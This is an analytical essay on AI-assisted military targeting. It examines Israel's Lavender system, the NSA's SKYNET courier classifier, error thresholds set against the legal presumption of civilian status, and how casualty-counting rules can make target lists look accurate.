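B. said that the number of people marked "changed all the time", because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". His account mixes two kinds of change. He said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked "at a lower threshold", which sounds like a lower cut-off on the same scores. At other times the army defined an operative more broadly, and Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

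Lowering the cut-off adds people who resemble the training examples less closely, and raising it removes them. Broadening the definition can change the examples themselves, so police officers may score as high as fighters, and a stricter cut-off will not remove them. B. did not make clear whether the team had retrained the system or only adjusted its settings. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and changed its search parameters in the first weeks of the war, which could describe either.

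The count of 37,000 therefore applies to only one setting of the threshold, and B. called it the peak. Later accounts omit this detail. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) gives the figure as "at least 37,000" recommendations.

The sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior targets, the remaining identity check was whether the person was male. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, which was enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake.

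This check could catch a phone a militant had given to his wife. It would miss one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. It also did nothing about the labelling problem, because a male police officer passes it as easily as a male fighter. When no one opened the intelligence file, any man Lavender had marked was treated as an operative.

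B., one of the officers who defended the system, told +972 Magazine that he trusted statistics far more than the judgment of someone whose friend had just been killed. He had a point, since grief may make an officer too quick to label someone a militant, while a model treats identical files identically. Another officer said that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant, and that the army had to accept the errors. Both arguments assume that the system was designed to find the right people, but a model trained on loose labels applies them as consistently as one trained on careful labels.

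### What the military says

The Israeli military denies most of this. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's April 2024 reply that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military also told The Guardian that it used no artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with the talk from Unit 8200 the year before, unless the tool in the talk was a different one or the military had stopped using it.

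The Israel Defense Forces published a fuller statement in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises information about operatives of terrorist organisations. According to the statement, the database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for treating him as a target. The IDF says that a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians.

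The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people and on whether analysts had to examine each case. On other points they may be describing different things, since the statement sets out what the rules require, while the officers described what they did during a particular few weeks. A rule that a human must identify every target does not set a minimum time for doing so, and the statement gives no figures for how long analysts spent or how many names they rejected.

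Even the IDF's own account leaves open how people were labeled. It says its tools work with intelligence that analysts have previously "gathered, assessed, and categorized". A database of operatives, like a classifier, needs a rule for who counts as an operative. If analysts recorded police officers as operatives, the next analyst to look up an officer would see that officer listed as one, whether or not the system used machine learning.

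Noah Sylvia wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that nobody can fully judge the disputed claims unless the military opens its systems. The testimony is also not entirely consistent. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that the army added everyone on the list to its tracking systems some weeks after that. They may have served in different units or misremembered.

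The later film *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) adds witnesses but is not an independent investigation. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, some of whose testimony Abraham had already published. Woodcock and Rehak's legal analysis takes its facts from published reports. The many accounts of Lavender come largely from one reporter's sources, a few official talks and texts, and the military's denials.

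### Ninety per cent of what?

The sources said that before the army approved wide use of Lavender, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found the system 90% accurate. Journalists and scholars have since repeated that Lavender has a 10% error rate.

The 90% figure covers only people whom Lavender had selected, so it doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. It also applies to one cut-off and one definition, and both reportedly changed afterwards. On a day when the army lowered the cut-off, the share of mistakes was probably higher than 10%. These limits matter more than sampling error, which would be about 3 or 4 percentage points either way for a result of 90% from a sample of 300.

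A larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that they measured accuracy "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas", but later in the same article it takes the result to mean that 10% of the targets "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". A civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas, so flagging him would count as correct under the first standard but as an error under the second.

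Suppose the staff did check for affiliation, and let q be the share of the affiliated people who were outside the military wing. Then the share of targets outside the military wing is:

0.10 + 0.90 × q

Nobody has published q, the share of the affiliated people who had a civilian job. If q is zero, the error rate is 10%, or 3,700 of the 37,000 people. If q is 20%, the error rate is 28%, or about 10,400 people, and if q is 50%, it is 55%.

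The size of the list is a reason to doubt that q was zero. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 of them. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Fighters from Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find nearly every member of the Hamas wing as well. That would be very surprising for a search aimed at junior men whom Israel had not been tracking. The pre-war estimates may have been too low. Otherwise, either the 90% included people outside the armed wings, or the staff took their sample when the threshold was higher and the list shorter.

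The Guardian attributes the check to Unit 8200, which also developed Lavender. No account reports what instructions the reviewers had, how often they disagreed, or whether they consulted intelligence that Lavender had not used. If they worked from the same phone records, they could easily have missed the brother carrying a militant's phone.

The IDF says its written procedure allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A police officer or rescue worker does not qualify as a target just by doing his job. Reviewers with the files could repeat the exercise by applying this definition to the same several hundred names, and could work out q in a few weeks.

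## Cut-offs and rules for doubt: how errors are weighed against each other

Suppose reviewers repeated Lavender's accuracy check and found that 28% of the people on the list had civilian jobs. They would know how often the list was wrong, but not whether that was too often. That depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian compared with leaving a fighter alive. Anyone who sets a cut-off takes a position on that comparison, even if they only type a number into a settings page.

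### The price of each mistake

An officer has to decide whether to attack a man who is a fighter with probability p. Let A be the cost of attacking him if he is a civilian (a false positive), and B the cost of sparing him if he is a fighter (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of attacking is (1 − p)A, the chance that he is a civilian multiplied by the cost of that mistake. The expected cost of sparing him is pB. Attacking is the cheaper choice only if

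(1 − p)A < pB

which is the same as

p > A ÷ (A + B)

Only the ratio of A to B matters, so the officer must decide how many spared fighters are as bad as one dead civilian, but he doesn't need to give a life an absolute value. An outsider who knows the cut-off can use the same formula to calculate the ratio that the cut-off implies.

| Cut-off | Implied cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative | Civilians among 100 people exactly at the cut-off |
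|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 5 |

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the cut-off for conviction is a 10 ÷ 11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. If the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it ran short of targets, as one of its officers said, it in effect gave less weight to wrongly killing a person on those days.

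The right cut-off also depends on what the army will do to the people above it. Suppose missing a fighter is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping a traveller at a checkpoint. The cut-off for a stop is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the minibus driver has a 30% chance of being a fighter, soldiers may reasonably question him. An air strike would require a much higher probability, so a list of "operatives" with a single cut-off cannot be right for both purposes.

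The formula assumes that the officer must attack now or never. But he can often watch the man for another week or send soldiers to arrest him, which makes sparing the man tonight less harmful. With A = 4 and B = 1, the cut-off is 0.8. If a chance of arrest tomorrow reduces B to 0.25, the cut-off rises to 4 ÷ 4.25, or about 0.94.

It also assumes that the scores are true probabilities, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 are fighters. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. In the hypothetical town where analysts had labelled rescue workers as operatives, people with the rescue workers' pattern scored 0.8, but only 5% of them were fighters. An officer there who chose a cut-off of 0.75 would believe he was treating a dead civilian as three times as bad as a missed fighter. But he would be attacking people with a 5% chance of being fighters, which makes sense only if a missed fighter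 is at least 19 times as bad as a dead civilian.

### The presumption of civilian status

The law of war contains no such number. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Taken literally, this rule would protect a person whenever there was the slightest doubt. That amounts to a cut-off of 1, and an army could hardly ever attack enemies who don't wear uniforms.

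Many states objected to the literal reading. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* quotes the ICRC's resulting conclusion that an attacker in doubt must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". The ICRC added that states had hardly addressed the issue in non-international conflicts. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC kept the presumption but accepted that soldiers cannot meet the standard of a criminal trial. They must be as certain as they reasonably can be, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to their own side (B) or to civilians (A).

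The Pentagon's lawyers rejected the presumption of civilian status in the 2015 Law of War Manual, arguing that it might require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts that they also feared the presumption would increase the danger to civilians. Fighters who expect the benefit of the doubt have more reason to dress and live like civilians, and soldiers who have been fooled may stop giving it.

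On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless "the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. In announcing the change, the department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they knew. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the new duty could endanger both groups.

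The department changed the presumption from which a decision starts but left open the threshold, meaning how much evidence is enough to overcome that presumption. A military lawyer complained about this in the same Articles of War series. He wrote that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that he could not imagine telling a commander to presume that a target was a civilian without being able to say how certain the commander had to be to overcome that presumption. The serving lawyers he had spoken to all disliked the change. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the update created confusion about how to implement it.

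The presumption can matter even without a threshold. Suppose 60% of the men in a village are fighters and an army regards the two errors as equally bad. The formula alone would allow soldiers to shoot the first man they met, knowing only where he lives. The natural reading of the 2023 text would not, because no information indicates that this man is a fighter. If the village's base rate counted as information about him, the presumption would protect nobody in the places where civilians live closest to fighters.

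The 2023 wording still appears to be in force. In 2026 an analysis on Just Security cited the paragraph as the rule that schools are presumed civilian, and the site's *Expert Q&A* on the war with Iran cited it among the limits on cluster munitions. But the presumption only works if people insist on it, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

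### Near certainty and reasonable certainty

American presidents have added their own standards for strikes outside conventional war zones. Obama's 2013 rules set a standard of near certainty. Biden's 2022 policy required operators to have the president's permission and "near certainty" that a strike would harm no civilians (Kokotakis 2023). Hegseth signed a directive in 2025 that relaxed these limits and, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, widened the range of people commanders could target. The order for the boat strikes reportedly requires only "reasonable certainty" about the targets' affiliation.

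The government has never published a figure for either phrase. If we guess that near certainty means 0.95 and reasonable certainty means 0.8, then moving from the first to the second means that one dead civilian counts as much as 4 missed fighters instead of 19. An officer who thinks near certainty means 0.99 is in effect counting one dead civilian as much as 99 missed fighters.

Trump's first-term rules for drone strikes replaced Obama's, and the government released them in redacted form after lawsuits by the *New York Times* and the ACLU. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* criticises them for abandoning most constraints. The *Times* reported in 2021 that in some countries officials had kept the requirement of "near certainty" that strikes would not harm women and children, but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.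 The difficulty of telling civilian men from fighters does not justify this lower standard, because it already lowers the probability that an analyst can honestly report. Lowering the required certainty as well counts that difficulty twice, and in effect judges that a civilian man's life matters less.

It also matters whether the standard applies to each person or to the whole strike. Five men are riding in a truck, and analysts are 95% sure of each one. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

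0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Men who travel together often belong to the same side, so the true figure is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 0.95. An officer can be nearly certain about each man in the truck and still have close to a one in four chance of killing a civilian.

Lawyers have good reasons for avoiding percentages. One number could hardly fit both a patrol under fire and a strike planned for days. Evidence such as an informant's tip has no natural probability, and an analyst who has to supply one may write down whatever figure gets the strike approved. The Pentagon's manual says that proportionality, the rule against attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, is also hard to calculate because "the comparison is often between unlike quantities and values". Lawyers therefore tend to appeal to a person's judgment. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*,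 for example, says that evidence about an object's future use must be reliable enough for "a reasonable commander" to act on it.

Armies probably also prefer "near certainty" to a number for a less respectable reason, because nobody can check whether they have met it. An army that published a threshold of 0.95 would be announcing that it was prepared to be wrong about one in twenty of the people at the threshold, and relatives of the dead would quote the figure.

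A program that turns scores into a list compares each score with a cut-off, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. If the lawyers decline, an engineer or an intelligence officer will choose it, perhaps to keep the list to a manageable length.

### SKYNET and its seven couriers

The best public record of how an intelligence agency tested such a program comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 leaked slides dated June 2012. The NSA was trying to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its analysts had phone records, but not the content of calls, for about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. They used 80 features to search for phones with movement and calling patterns like those of known couriers' phones, rather than following chains of contacts.

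They had only seven known courier phones (strictly, seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card). To test a method, they set one of the seven aside, trained the program on the other six and a sample of random phones, and checked whether it could pick out the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed the random phones did not belong to couriers, which is reasonable because couriers are so rare.

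The analysts' first method compared every phone with the average of the known couriers. When they set the cut-off so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, lowered that rate to 0.18%. To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the rate fell to 0.008%.

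Both rates sound tiny, but the program was scanning a whole country:

0.18% × 55,000,000 = 99,000 phones

0.008% × 55,000,000 = 4,400 phones

As with the rifles in the hypothetical district, the chance that a flagged phone belongs to a courier depends on how common couriers are. Nobody has published the number of couriers, so the table shows results for three possible values. In each case, the program finds half of the couriers.

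| Couriers in Pakistan | Flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | Flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the better rate, a flagged phone would have a 50% chance of belonging to a courier only if al-Qaeda's leaders had about 8,800 couriers. The chance would reach a cut-off of 0.95 only if they had about 167,000. The leaders were a small group of men in hiding, so they surely had far fewer than 8,800.

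The test was also too small to support such precise rates. The results table in the NSA's *SKYNET* slides lists 100,000 random phones, so 0.008% means eight phones. Chance could easily have made it four or fifteen, which would put the national total anywhere from about 2,000 to 8,000. The miss rate is even less certain. With only seven couriers, it cannot be exactly half, and a program that finds four of the seven may have a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

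Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) quotes his concerns that there were very few known terrorists and that the agency might have trained and tested the program on the same records. The slides show that the analysts held out each known courier in turn, which partly addresses the second concern but not the first. The seven couriers were also the ones the United States had managed to identify, and more careful couriers may use their phones differently. The extra examples were biased too, because somebody chose them for travelling as a courier was expected to travel.

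Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one the program scored highest probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. US intelligence had listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, though he denied being one. A reporter who arranges secret meetings with militant leaders will travel much like one of their couriers, and phone records do not show which he is.

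### A lead for analysts

The SKYNET slides describe an experiment and do not mention strikes, so they do not support the 2016 headlines suggesting that the program might have killed thousands of innocent people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which also arrived at 99,000 false positives, warned that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had later refined or abandoned the program. Just Security's article on doubt said officials were unlikely to have used SKYNET alone to choose targets and more likely to have used it as one source among several. Legally, a program that is sometimes wrong is no different from an informant who is sometimes wrong, and what matters is how much weight people give it.

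The NSA's analysts do not seem to have planned to pursue 4,400 phones either; they looked at the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency was collecting intelligence on them. Among active Pakistani phones picked at random, the share was below one in 500. A list with about 33 times the usual share of people already under suspicion is a sensible place to start looking, although being tasked does not make someone a courier.

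We can use the case of 100 couriers and the better error rate to estimate how much further work it takes to turn a lead into a target. Suppose analysts check every flagged phone against three new sources in turn, each of which correctly confirms 90% of couriers and wrongly confirms 5% of everyone else.

| Stage | Couriers remaining | Others remaining | Share who are couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET's list | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
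| After one check | 45 | 220 | 17% |
| After two checks | 40.5 | 11 | 79% |
| After three checks | 36.5 | 0.55 | 98.5% |

A very poor list can lead to a well-founded decision, as its defenders say, but only with three good sources that are independent of each other. A second program that uses the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes. An analyst who knows that the computer flagged a man may see his trips differently, just as the drone crew in Uruzgan saw a convoy differently once they suspected it. If the second and third checks only repeat the first, the share stays at 17%, no matter how many signatures are in the file.

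Just Security's article similarly warns that armies have invested heavily in tools that find suspects and much less in tools that establish who is a civilian. An analyst may then have five ways to confirm a suspicion and none to dismiss it. Even if all three sources correctly identify a man as a courier, he is not automatically a lawful target, because he might be delivering a letter to a commander's wife rather than orders for an attack.

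### Rudner, Jeffrey and a list of names

Philosophers of science debated whether experts can avoid weighing errors long before such programs existed. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

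In a 1956 reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step. He argued that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor treating a child and a vet treating a monkey face different consequences if the vaccine is bad, so no single verdict of "safe" can serve them both. If the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own cut-off.

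This is a good description of how an intelligence agency might divide the work. The analyst reports that the minibus driver has a 30% chance of being a fighter. Given that estimate, the checkpoint commander stops him, but the air force leaves him alone. This way, the officers who answer for the outcome make the value judgments, and a lawyer can ask them to defend their cut-offs.

A system that outputs a list of names, however, has already applied a cut-off. Whoever set it accepted or rejected a hypothesis about each person, as Rudner described. The officer who receives the list cannot undo that decision. If the cut-off is 0.8, he doesn't know whether a name scored 0.81 or 0.99, and he never sees the man who scored 0.79. A ranked list like SKYNET's is a little better, because he can choose how far down to go, but a rank is not a probability. The phone ranked first may have a 90% chance of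 belonging to a courier or a 2% chance.

An engineer could respond by printing the probability beside each name, which would be an improvement but would not remove every judgment about errors. Nobody can read 55 million probabilities, so somebody still has to decide which ones reach the officer's screen. The training labels also contain earlier decisions. Heather Douglas made a similar point about laboratory science in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some growths were borderline, and calling one malignant risked needless regulation, while calling it benign risked harm to the public. The pathologists had to weigh these errors before anyone could calculate a probability. An analyst has to do the same when he marks a borderline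 file yes or no, such as the file of a man who drove fighters under threat.

Jeffrey's supporters could extend his advice to the labels. The analyst could mark the driver's file 0.4 instead of yes or no, and a model can learn from such labels. This deals with doubts about the facts, such as whether the driver was threatened. It does not help when people agree that he drove under threat but disagree about whether such a driver is a member.

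Rudner had anticipated part of Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, which seems right for a person. That answer is less convincing for software, because somebody has to decide that the program's probabilities are reliable enough to use, and should demand more evidence if officers will use them to choose whom to kill. The NSA did not have that evidence for SKYNET. It had seven confirmed couriers in total, and would have needed dozens at a score of 0.9 alone to check whether phones with that score belong to couriers nine times out of ten.

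## Counting the dead: how a category can confirm itself

To check whether its scores are reliable, an army has to find out afterwards who the people it selected really were. A missile strike often leaves too little evidence for that, so officials fill the gaps with an assumption. If they assume what the army assumed when it chose its targets, the count of the dead will agree with the target list, whether or not the list was accurate.

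### Military-age males

In May 2012, Becker and Shane reported in the *New York Times* article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that President Obama had accepted a disputed method of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes. Several officials said this method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as ..." unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

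Officials defended this as simple logic. Al-Qaeda was insular and paranoid, one said, and innocent neighbours do not ride towards the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. Another official made a narrower claim to ProPublica, that if fighting-age men are in a house where the government knows people are building explosives or planning an attack, it assumes they are all involved. That inference is fair for a bomb workshop but much weaker for a "strike zone", which might include the road outside and the house next door.

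Some officials outside the CIA were worried enough to complain to the White House. One called the method "guilt by association". "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," an official said.

*Sex and Drone Strikes*, a paper critical of the practice, separates three points at which being male might count against someone: when officials choose a target, when they estimate how many bystanders a strike would kill, and when they classify the dead. At the second point, if officials assume that a man near the target is a militant, his likely death gives them no reason to hold fire. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner in Yemen, and the men travelling with him. The women in his group had left in a separate vehicle. The Council on Foreign Relations' article on signature strikes quotes an official: "If the women hadn't gotten into another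 car, we wouldn't have fired." The CIA did not know who all the men were, and one turned out to be an American citizen.

The paper argues that sex should never count as evidence of militancy, even in a place where most men are militants, because nobody can change it to regain protection. Sex carries some information, since armed groups have few women. But in the hypothetical district where 200 of 10,000 men were fighters, anyone who assumed that a man was a fighter would be wrong 98% of the time. Officials could reply that the dead are not a random sample of men, because the army had some reason to target them, but that assumes the army chose well, which the count was supposed to test.

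*‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, by the British research charity AOAV, calls the result almost a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also cites a list of people killed by drones in Pakistan, on which 607 of 610 adults were men, as a sign that sex plays a central role in targeting. The figure is weak evidence for this, because a programme that killed only fighters would produce almost the same one.

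### A hundred dead

Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 people. Investigators confirm that 40 were fighters and 10 were civilians. They cannot identify the other 50, all of them men.

| Treatment of the 50 unidentified men | Calculation | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as fighters | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| Count them as civilians | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |

Leaving the men out assumes that fighters are as common among them as among the people investigators identified. That is unlikely, because a dead child is easy to classify as a civilian and a well-known commander as a fighter, while a farmer and a new recruit may look the same. The investigators know only that between 10% and 60% of the dead were civilians.

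The reported American rule also makes the count a poor measure of success. Let f be the true share of fighters among the men killed, and d the chance that investigators find proof to clear a dead civilian. Everyone they do not clear goes down as a fighter, so the recorded share of fighters is

1 − (1 − f) × d

Proof of innocence is hard to find in a place where officials cannot visit the site or interview witnesses, so suppose d is 10%.

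| True share of fighters | Recorded share of fighters |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 94% |
| 0% | 90% |

A campaign that hit no fighters would still report 90% success. Better targeting would barely change the figures. The quickest way to improve them would be to investigate less, because if d were zero, every man killed would be counted as a fighter. Becker and Shane suggest that this counting method may partly explain official claims of extraordinarily few civilian deaths, such as the 2011 claim of none for almost a year.

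Outside groups that record casualties also have to separate combatants from civilians. Many borrow their categories from international humanitarian law. Every Casualty's *Combatant status* notes that these groups stress that their entries prove nothing legally, and that they use the law only as the most authoritative source of definitions. Several publish a minimum and a maximum so readers can see how much of the total is in doubt.

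### The American drone figures

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published death totals for 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015. The totals covered countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia but not Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that had been tracking the strikes, replied the same day with its own figures, which appear in Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

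| | US government | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 64–116 | 380–801 |
| Minimum total killed | 2,436 | 2,753 |
| Civilian share, using the minimum figures | 2.6% | 13.8% |

ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) denies that the government treated all military-age males near a target as combatants. It says the civilian figure includes people for whom there was too little evidence to call them combatants, which is the opposite of the rule reported in the *Times*. But The Intercept (2016) notes that former officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that same week that the practice had existed until recently. Both accounts could be true if the government changed its rule. In that case, the totals depend on whether anyone reclassified the dead from earlier years, and ODNI published no yearly figures that would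 show whether this happened.

The two totals are close, so it is tempting to conclude that both sides counted the same bodies and labelled them differently. AOAV reads the figures in this way. Subtracting the minimum number of civilians from the minimum total gives a different picture:

government: 2,436 − 64 = 2,372

Bureau: 2,753 − 380 = 2,373

The two sides give almost the same number of non-civilian deaths, but the Bureau counts about 300 more deaths overall, nearly all of them civilian. The match may be a coincidence, since the two minimums need not refer to the same people, and the Bureau's upper figure of 801 civilian deaths is high enough that the government could have counted many civilians as combatants. Only a list of deaths by strike could show how much of the gap comes from the counting rule and how much from deaths the government missed.

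The government certainly missed some civilian deaths at first. In December 2009 a strike on a camp in Yemen killed 41 civilians, half of them children, according to a later investigation by the journalist Jeremy Scahill. A leaked record of a meeting between General David Petraeus and Yemen's president shows that the US government was unaware of the toll. Those 41 deaths would make up more than a third of ODNI's highest figure for all seven years.

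ODNI gives two main reasons to trust its own numbers, and both are reasonable. Armed groups plant false reports of civilian deaths in the local media, and the government has video, intercepts and informants that outsiders lack. But ODNI lists intelligence from before the strike among the evidence it uses to decide who the dead were. If a man's file contains nothing else, reviewers will repeat the judgment that led to the strike.

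The definitions differ too. ODNI may count someone as a member of an armed group for doing work similar to that of a state's soldiers, which is close to the test in the US manual. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, described reading official accounts of insurgents killed and thinking, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks." Under a broad enough definition, reviewers can count a cook as a combatant even when they know what he did.

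### Names and bodies in Gaza

The best-known figure for Gaza depends on the opposite assumption. In August 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described a classified list kept by Israeli military intelligence. It named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army had marked about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as probable. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted 53,000 deaths by then:

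8,900 ÷ 53,000 ≈ 17%

The journalists concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. This figure counts anyone missing from the army's list as a civilian, as does the last row of the table for the hundred dead. The investigation's sources said the list was incomplete. It left out members whose bodies the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war, and the list, which the sources said came from captured documents, could easily lack many of them. The true share of civilians could therefore be below 83%, by an amount that depends on how many dead fighters are missing from the list.

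| Unlisted dead fighters | Total dead fighters | Civilian share of 53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 | 83% |
| One for every two on the list | 13,350 | 75% |
| One for each on the list | 17,800 | 66% |
| Two for each on the list | 26,700 | 50% |

Israeli officials said in December 2023 that two civilians had been killed for each fighter, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the ratio at roughly one to one in May 2024. For the first ratio to hold in May 2025, the army would have to have killed as many unlisted fighters as listed ones. For the second, it would have to have killed twice as many. That is possible, but the army would then be unable to name half of the fighters it claimed in the first case, and two-thirds in the second.

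Correcting other errors could raise the civilian share. The army may have listed people who were not fighters, and an armed wing also has clerks and mechanics whom the ICRC would regard as civilians. Studies suggest that the ministry's toll was too low, perhaps by tens of thousands. The journalists argued that the civilian share could therefore be even higher, although the uncounted dead may also include fighters.

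The army did not dispute the figures at first, and told the reporters that counting dead militants was a complex process that drew on many sources. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were "incorrect" and did not reflect what was in its systems. It gave no other number and no explanation.

Higher official totals had come from field reports. A security source said that early in the war the army relied on commanders reporting "I killed five terrorists". One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Being unarmed removes the most obvious reason for calling someone a terrorist, though it does not make him a civilian. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said an intelligence source who had accompanied troops. He said that if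 he had believed the brigade, he would have concluded that it had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in its area.

The commander of Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, sent his staff a daily graph of militants killed, which they called the "war dashboard". Itzhak Brik, a retired general, said that measuring success by the number of dead led people to lie about it. Recording deaths by name made lying harder, because intelligence staff had to attach a specific piece of evidence to each death they recorded as certain. Better record-keeping reduced the army's total from about 17,000 in an earlier database to 8,900, even as the war went on.

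### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines whether Maven changed the number of civilians killed in Somalia. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017, when it reportedly arrived at a base used by US special forces, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results.

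| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a higher toll per strike, which may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and in samples this small a rise from one in seven to one in five could easily happen by luck.

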